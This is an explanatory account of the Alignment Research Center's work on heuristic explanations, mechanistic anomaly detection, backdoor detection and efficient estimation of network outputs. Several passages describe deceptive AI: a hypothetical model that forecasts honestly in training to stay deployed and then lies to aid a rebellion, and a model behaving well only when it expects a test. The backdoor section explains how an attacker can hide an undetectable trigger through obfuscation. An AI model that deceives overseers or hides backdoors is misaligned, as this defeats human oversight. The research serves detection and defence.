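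ARC's researchers were most excited by their least finished approach, which would tell the two reporters apart by tracing, inside the network, why each one's answers fit together. The translator's answers fit together because the predictor's own calculations reflect a consistent world, while the simulator's do so because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. ARC acknowledged that it could not say what a "reason" is. It later described its next open problem, how to formalise the presumption of independence, as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for outputs that a network produces for unusual reasons, came out of the same line of thought.

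The report contains short programs in pseudocode but no training runs. One of its penalties would have required training a second predictor alongside the first, but the report explains the penalty and its flaw in a few lines. ARC could have afforded small experiments, so their absence was its choice. The $274,000 it paid in the contest would have covered about 11,000 of the $25 Atari runs from 2017. That sum would not have bought a frontier model, so the enabling explanation is still possible for experiments of that size.

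## Heuristic explanations: ARC's second problem

In the vault problem that Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, a network may predict a picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have faked the picture. ARC's researchers could not yet say what makes one of these, and not the other, the reason for a given prediction.

Christiano took up that question in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The network's developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds usually stay put, but that explanation applies to any well-trained network, including one that has just forecast a fake. Christiano wanted an answer that starts from the weights and ends with the forecast, millions of pixels showing one diamond from several angles, unchanged over time. A simple network might directly represent lasting objects, including the diamond. In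 a network that simulates atoms and light, the diamond might stay in view because its atoms form a stable arrangement and keep reflecting light the same way.

He did not expect anyone to be able to prove that such a simulation keeps diamonds in place, so he needed something weaker than a proof but still derived from the weights.

### Independent until someone finds a connection

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from something mathematicians already do. When they can't work out how two quantities X and Y are related, they often assume that there is no relation and see what follows:

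E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Here E stands for the expected value, or average. If someone later finds a relation, they revise the estimate. The paper credits a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly the same form.

The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln² x, which is 1 in 191 near one million. Adding up these probabilities for every x up to one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

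But x and x + 2 are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Among any three consecutive values of x, only one makes neither x nor x + 2 a multiple of 3. Independence would give a share of (2/3)² = 4/9 instead of 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. Larger primes bring smaller reductions.

| Divisibility taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
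|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,250 |
| By 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| Also by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Also by 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Also by 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | – | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this estimate takes only a few lines. The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate worse. Christiano and his co-authors accept this and do not require every valid argument to improve an estimate.

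Sometimes an overlooked relation overturns the whole estimate. For neighbouring numbers x and x + 1, assuming independence again gives 6,250 pairs of primes. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but the equation has none. The possible solutions are closely connected, because any one would generate others through an algebraic identity. Taking this into account eventually lowers the probability from 1 to 0. These probabilities therefore account for bad luck but not for the chance that someone has missed a connection.

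### What an estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for weaker arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It reads the definition of a quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. It needs to handle several arguments at once because one person may have a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

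| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the program reads |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X leaves its estimate unchanged |
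| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates |

Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator that met all six requirements, and they could state the ones about irrelevant arguments and independence only informally. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, carries averages, variances and correlations through a calculation step by step. It treats any correlation nobody has pointed out as zero, which can produce impossible results.

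Suppose five quantities in a row each have a variance of 1, each pair of neighbours has a covariance of 0.9, and we want to estimate the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. Treating the other covariances as zero gives 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. Replacing −2.2 with 0 would avoid the contradiction but throw away information. A more sensible guess is that covariance falls with distance, to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 for quantities two, three and four places apart, which gives about 1.06. The researchers could make such guesses efficiently for simple patterns like this one, but did not know how to do it in general.

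Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), later explored the requirements of linearity and respect for proofs in logical circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

A program that runs a network on random inputs and averages the results would also count as an estimator under the paper's definition, but ARC wanted a different kind. Suppose a sum has a billion terms, with no reason to expect them to be positive or negative. Someone works out 1,000 of the terms, and each is 7. Sampling gives an estimate of seven billion. The kind of estimator ARC wanted would give 7,000, because it would count the other terms as zero until someone found out why these are 7.

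The sampler is almost certainly closer to the truth here, and Christiano and his co-authors agreed that evidence from sampling can be more convincing than a heuristic argument. But sampling doesn't explain why the terms are 7. The difference matters for alignment because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on a rare one.

The paper also contains a result about debate, which Christiano had worked on at OpenAI. In a simplified version, a long list of hidden numbers contains twice as many −1s as 2s, so the total is about zero. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns revealing numbers. Each pair of turns reveals a 2 and a −1 and raises the estimate by 1. After 100 pairs it stands at 100, although neither debater has said anything false. The researchers concluded that an estimator can't safely accept arguments from people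 who want a particular answer unless it considers how they chose those arguments.

The subject was not entirely new to Christiano. In 2014, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote a paper on how to assign probabilities to logical statements, so the planned-return explanation fits this work better than it fits ELK. The immediate cause of the work was ARC's own failure to define a reason, not a result from OpenAI, and the 2022 paper needed almost no compute. The paper came out in November, close to his deadline for judging the theoretical work. ARC continued the work even though the paper's main problem was still unsolved.

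### The right picture for the wrong reason

ARC wanted explanations partly for a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault, it would have three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and the owners are sure that it is really there.
2. Find an explanation of why the network forecasts a diamond in those situations.
3. When the network forecasts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and raise the alarm if it does not.

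This method can flag an input that looks completely normal if the network handles it in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

Suppose the explanation is that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and keep reflecting light into the cameras. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief tampers with the cameras instead, they no longer record light from the diamond.

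Even a copy correct down to the last atom would not fit the explanation. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas the thief has made a huge disturbance that happens to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suggested that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, perhaps nobody has stolen it.

The owners would no longer have to train a reporter and hope it translates honestly. They would still need a set of situations they know are free of tampering, and a way to decide when an explanation still applies.

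Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that deceives its developers. He imagined a model that wants as many paper clips as possible and makes accurate forecasts in training so that its developers keep it. Once in use, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. Its answers would then depend on its strategy in a way they had not in training. The developers could shut it down, though in some situations that would be too late.

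He suggested more ordinary cases for experiments, such as a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The language model writing the story may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and represent the character as not knowing it.

In 2022 ARC spent about a third of its research time on defining explanations and another third on figuring out how to use them to detect anomalies. The plan also required a way to find explanations for a given network. Christiano thought there was a good chance this would be impossible.

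In June 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He did not think anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic. He listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

That is a considerable retreat, since in 2022 this was how ARC meant to get from explanations back to ELK. ARC now mainly hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough. This plan requires a very good estimator and a definition of catastrophe, but nobody has to say which reasons are normal.

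Other researchers have tried simpler detectors on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) reports that some did well on particular tasks but none worked for every model and task.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes measuring how surprising a fact still is once someone has explained it. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess at a coin flip is worth one bit. The method is called surprise accounting, and the total has two parts:

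total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part discourages explanations that work only because someone has added many convenient details, and the second discourages those that leave most of the fact unexplained.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs go into two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

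With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, or 256 bits. Part of the explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time if its two inputs are random and unrelated. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching connections, and in each pair the NOT gates are either the same or different, depending on the layer. Describing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation. Because of the pattern, the two halves tend to give opposite answers, so the chance that the final gate outputs "true" rises to about 78%. The bits saved by this higher probability barely offset the 15 added.

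Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each of the 7 pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes the halves always give opposite answers, for the same reason that "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One of two opposite answers is always true, which completes the explanation.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
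|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random, making the other half a negated copy of it, and joining the two with an OR gate, so he had no reason to expect an explanation much shorter than 23 bits. If a network has only memorised facts, the best explanation may be a table listing them.

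Counting bits is easy in this example because the researcher knew how he had made the circuit. For a trained network, someone would first have to decide what kinds of patterns an explanation can mention. ARC suggested writing a general explanation with many adjustable numbers and using gradient descent to reduce the total surprise while the network trains. The circuit example does not test whether this would work.

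### Neither a proof nor a description for people

The OR-gate explanation saves almost 150 bits without proving anything, and ARC thinks large networks will need explanations of this kind. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network could interact, including ways that hardly matter. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each shifting the result up or down by 0.01. Without further information, a proof must allow for a total error of 100. If the errors are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1.

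ARC supported a project by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network. Their shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network but gave looser bounds. ARC took this as a sign that proofs are useful for thinking about explanations but unworkable for large networks.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, already reason heuristically. If they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds into a later curve detector, they normally assume without proof that no hidden "anti-curve" neuron cancels it out. They change their minds if someone finds one.

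Unlike most of them, ARC does not require that people understand the result. Its explanations would be mathematical objects for a program to use, perhaps about as large as the network itself. ARC doubts that everything relevant to safety inside a network will make sense to people, the same worry that made ELK difficult. But nobody could tell that such an explanation was wrong by reading it, so people would have to trust the estimator.

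### Does every coincidence have a reason?

This work depends on networks doing things for reasons that someone could write down. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) takes its name from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

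ARC's version is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, a little over a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is about e^−1024, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have none, such as one that flips every bit. The reason is easy to see in that circuit, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

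ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. If the second condition applied to every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC allows mistakes on some circuits, so it asks for much less than a proof.

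An earlier version used circuits that always output 1, which a program could have checked by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. In the final version, sampling does not help when n is large, because the forbidden outputs are too rare to find that way even in a typical circuit.

Some coincidences happen by chance and need no further explanation. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, pointed out that ten bits are enough to specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen, and there is no need to look for a reason behind each one. The principle applies when such coincidences happen much more often than that.

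*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC thinks the conjecture itself, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a good reason, ARC might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction.

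Even if the conjecture is true and short explanations exist, finding them could be extremely hard. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code than from running it. ARC therefore wants to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. As of June 2026, its researchers did not fully understand any non-trivial example of describing such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

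### Objections and ARC's answers

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 published the most detailed criticism of its plans after he left. While there, he had offered to write up the plans, but he never felt he understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking well enough. By the time he left, he gave the full programme about a 0% chance of success. He thought his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

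His biggest worry was about facts that a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains the pattern further. But if ARC accepts some regularities as brute facts, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as another. If it accepted that one, it might overlook a model that behaves well only because it expects a test.

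The opposite mistake would be to explain too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. A program rewarded for better explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's laws before reaching anything relevant to deception. When Christiano left, ARC had no method for deciding what to explain.

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC. ARC no longer accepts that any fact about a pure computation has no explanation. If losing its queen makes a chess program much less likely to win against a given opponent, ARC should be able to derive the size of the effect from the program more accurately than it could measure it by playing out games. Only facts about outside data still have to come from observation, and ARC would prefer the simplest facts that account for the network's performance.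 "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

ARC also no longer expects to choose which questions an explanation should cover. It expects a trillion-parameter network to have one explanation of about the same size, which would help answer typical questions about it. Christiano called the new answers bolder and easier to prove wrong, but did not claim that his critic would find them more comforting.

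This largely answers the charge that ARC had no clear line between what it must explain and what it may take for granted. It does so by requiring ARC to explain every computation a network has learned, which Christiano acknowledged makes the task bigger. ARC also hasn't tested whether it can separate facts about the data from facts about the model. The former researcher thanked Christiano but said he was no longer close enough to the work to comment.

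Another objection concerned explanations that refer to goals. People expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Similarly, the vault's cameras might show a diamond because a competent AI system wants them to, but this explanation also holds if the system fakes the picture. The problem returns if the system builds another AI system to do the work. Christiano agreed that an aligned system might fail to align the systems it builds. ARC would try to give it good methods, as it tries to do for human researchers, but could not promise that all future systems would be aligned.

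The former researcher also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic reason for it. They are more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that there is a reason people have missed.

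A commenter on ARC's 2024 overview of its research liked heuristic arguments but saw no good evidence that they belonged at the foundation of such a large plan. He compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive physics from simple programs. He thought surprise accounting could measure an existing explanation, but did not show that better assumptions about independence would lead to better explanations. He wanted ARC to start from real networks, for example by asking what should count as independent when a network recognises the texture of a cat's fur.

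One of ARC's researchers called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and said his reply did not fully answer it. He still thought a mathematical approach was worth trying, partly because interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. But he conceded that ARC had concentrated too much on one very specific kind of explanation. In reply to the former researcher, he wrote that ARC's top priority should be finding and testing concrete points of disagreement.

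## Results from theorems and small networks, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, ARC also published results on narrower questions that its researchers could answer with proofs or measurements. The earliest concerned a model that behaves well on almost every input but badly on one rare input, the kind of failure ARC hoped to catch with mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Detecting a backdoor

An attacker can give a model a backdoor, a change that leaves its behaviour normal except on one secret input, the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives. Christiano did his part of the work before he left for government in April 2024.

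They described the problem as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from F. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to tell which.

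The defender can read the whole function. The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise it could make the backdoor impossible to detect. For example, suppose every function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose the f that answers 1 there, then move the 1 to a random input to get f*. The defender couldn't distinguish f with a random input from f* with the trigger, because in both cases the function's 1 would be at a random place unrelated to the input.

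If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible F is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best defender wins with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor. To achieve this, the defender collects the function's answers on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks what the new function predicts for the suspicious input. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses every input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 and enough repetitions keep the error rate to about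 0.15%.

In general this defence takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists wherever a fast learning algorithm does. But they proved that no fast defence exists for logical circuits of reasonable size, given two standard assumptions from cryptography. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then makes a reduced key that works everywhere except at the trigger, writes in the wrong answer there, and scrambles the whole circuit. A defender who can't undo the scrambling can't tell that the answer is wrong. ARC wanted to watch networks during training because of this same kind of scrambling.

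Defence is easier than learning for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in 2³⁰. Suppose the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Changing the answer for the trigger also changes it for every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original tree and the altered one. The depths of those two leaves must therefore add up to at least 60, so at least one leaf is 30 or more questions deep. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the attacker's altered tree, and the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

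The defender learns nothing about what the answer should be and looks only at how the tree reached it. ARC would like to do roughly the same with neural networks, but a method for decision trees is still far from one for neural networks. The negative result shows that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a circuit, not that ordinary training ever would, so it is less bleak than it may sound. The paper contains only proofs, so Christiano and his co-authors needed no trained model.

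### Rare outputs of language models

An AI company may run a model on far more inputs than it used in training, so a failure too rare to appear in tests could still happen in use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how likely such rare outputs are. Christiano advised them.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that other researchers had trained on web text and code. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would rank a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, they tested 256 fragments with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would nearly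 always give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

Two of their four methods use **importance sampling**, which means drawing inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then correcting for the bias. Suppose a model gives the output only when one particular word appears, and that word has a one-in-a-million chance. A researcher can draw inputs so that half of them contain the word, and count each success as 0.000002 of a success, since the word is 500,000 times as common as it should be. Half the draws succeed, so the average is one in a million. One method chooses each word fragment separately. The other changes one fragment at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of fragments that together produce the output.

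The other two use **activation extrapolation**, which needs no examples of the rare output. The better one records the model's internal state on many ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real states would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain some very rare outputs. The simpler one fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

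Both kinds of importance sampling beat the pairing method, which beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit did barely better than guessing the same number every time. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of words.

The method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, a cleverer form of sampling. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop the first method, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, no feasible search would find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do. The argument about hashes is sound,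 but none of the eight kinds of text tested a case like that. Real failures would also involve long plans or conversations rather than one word fragment.

There is some doubt about the scoring too. The loss for estimating q when the truth is p was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that a real user would not have those probabilities. It proposes different scoring and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance and are easy to sample.

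### Why ARC competes with sampling

In 2025 Eric Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a general conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As stated in ARC's *AlgZoo*, the conjecture is that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error at least as low as that of random sampling at any computing budget. The advice is information about structure in the network, such as a record of how training produced it. One ARC researcher wrote that the center's theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022.

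Sampling is hard to beat because it requires no understanding of the network. If a network's output varies with standard deviation σ, the average over N random inputs has a typical error of σ/√N, however complicated the network is. Training also relies on sampling, since developers estimate a model's loss from a batch of examples. But an event too rare to appear in the sample has no effect on the estimate, so training cannot correct it.

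The simplest case where analysis wins is a single ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks. It passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, calculus gives the average output exactly:

E[max(0, X)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.399s

The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584s, so the average of 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.006s. Getting within 0.0001s would take about 34 million samples, whereas the formula takes a few operations.

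ARC's intuition is that checking things blindly should never work better than choosing what to check. An estimator may pick at random which parts of a calculation to examine, as long as it does not assume that the rest looks the same. But in 2026 a researcher at ARC admitted that the organisation had no clear definition of "mechanistic". This makes the conjecture harder to refute, because ARC and a critic could disagree about which methods count as mechanistic.

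### Cumulant propagation through a random network

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The expected output of a single unit is easy to compute because its input is exactly Gaussian. Deeper in the network, each unit adds up the outputs of many others, and the total is only roughly Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, with Hilton and Christiano as senior authors, addressed this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) by further developing cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022.

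Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants from the third up are zero for a Gaussian. The method works through the network in order:

1. Start with the cumulants of the random inputs, which are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
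3. At each layer of ReLU units, estimate the new cumulants from the old ones with a series that stops after a few terms.
4. At the end, read off the first cumulant, which is the estimated average output.

Suppose four ReLU units each receive an independent Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1. Their outputs each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A unit in the next layer adds three of them with weight 0.5 and the fourth with weight −0.5. Its input has mean 0.5 × (3 − 1) × 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.25 × 0.341 = 0.341. If that input were Gaussian, the unit's average output would be 0.485. The true average is lower, about 0.468, because the input's distribution is skewed. Including the third cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.476.

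With only four units per layer, the remaining error is large. It shrinks in wider networks, where each total has many more parts and is closer to Gaussian. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with K. At a width of 256, there are 256 means, about 65,000 entries for variances and covariances, 17 million at third order and 4.3 billion at fourth. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that reduces the computation for third order and above by about a factor of n.

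They proved that for networks of any fixed depth, the compressed version reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is always faster for a wide enough network. The proof requires a fairly small ε and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

The theory also revealed a flaw in the simplest version of the method. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so the later terms of the series soon become negligible. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the width n grows, so cutting the series short for these terms leaves a large error. The researchers therefore calculate them separately. In a test without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as networks got wider, as the theory had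 predicted.

For the main comparison, they used ReLU networks 256 units wide, averaged the results over five sets of random weights, and gave both methods the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Starts to do worse once it tracks fourth-order cumulants |

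Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. This comparison is based on operation counts rather than running time. In ARC's code, steps that add little to the operation count take up most of the running time, though the researchers expected more programming work to fix this.

Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling grew for rare events. In this test, the network's last step output whether a value exceeded 3. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Plain sampling does worse than guessing zero for events this rare.

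Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, it can also replace sampling in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to copy a random one 16 units wide without running examples through either network. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method is only reliable for random weights and the copy's weights became less random as it learned.

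Wu and colleagues credit earlier work by Fischer and co-authors, who in 2022 used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC mainly added higher orders, an error analysis and a comparison with sampling. The result is the clearest success of ARC's programme so far, because it holds in theory for any fixed depth and in practice by a wide margin in shallow networks. However, it applies to random networks, whose behaviour nobody needs to predict.

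### AlgZoo and the 432-parameter network

AlgZoo is a collection of networks that ARC trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks in the family ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's researchers explained nearly all of this from the weights. The network bases its answer on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost the same. That gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the error rate as closely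 by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Under ARC's surprise accounting, this explanation comes to about 40 bits. The signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four easy regions for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and so counts the network as fully understood.

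Checking every region separately would not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The network for lists of three numbers has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work of analyzing it. ARC's estimate roughly matches sampling, and its researchers believe they more or less understand the network.

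The next network ARC's researchers worked on seriously handles lists of ten numbers. It has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. One of its 16 hidden units tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another tracks how much the latest has raised that maximum. Three more compute maxima, two of them with one earlier number left out. Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum drops to the second largest if that number was the largest, and otherwise stays the same. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units, and it was right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network are densely connected, and nobody at ARC could match them to parts of the handmade one. The small errors in the researchers' approximations also added up.

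ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Christiano wrote in the comments on *returning to arc* that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

A commenter there claimed to have done it already, with a calculation that gave an accuracy of 0.953019 and matched sampling exactly, but his code was private. Sampling would need more than 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so an exact match suggests that he may have sorted the errors in one sample instead of predicting them from the weights.

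### The white-box challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, opened a competition to improve on cumulant propagation. Entrants could use language models as much as they liked. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and that its researchers were very confident they could improve them. ARC had offered prizes before, but it considered those contests either more educational or less central to its research.

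An entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit. Only the last layer counts towards the score, which according to AIcrowd is

mean squared error × max(0.5, share of the computing budget used)

A lower score is better, and a program can halve its score by using half the budget or less. Programs can use any method, including sampling, though ARC expected the best methods not to use it.

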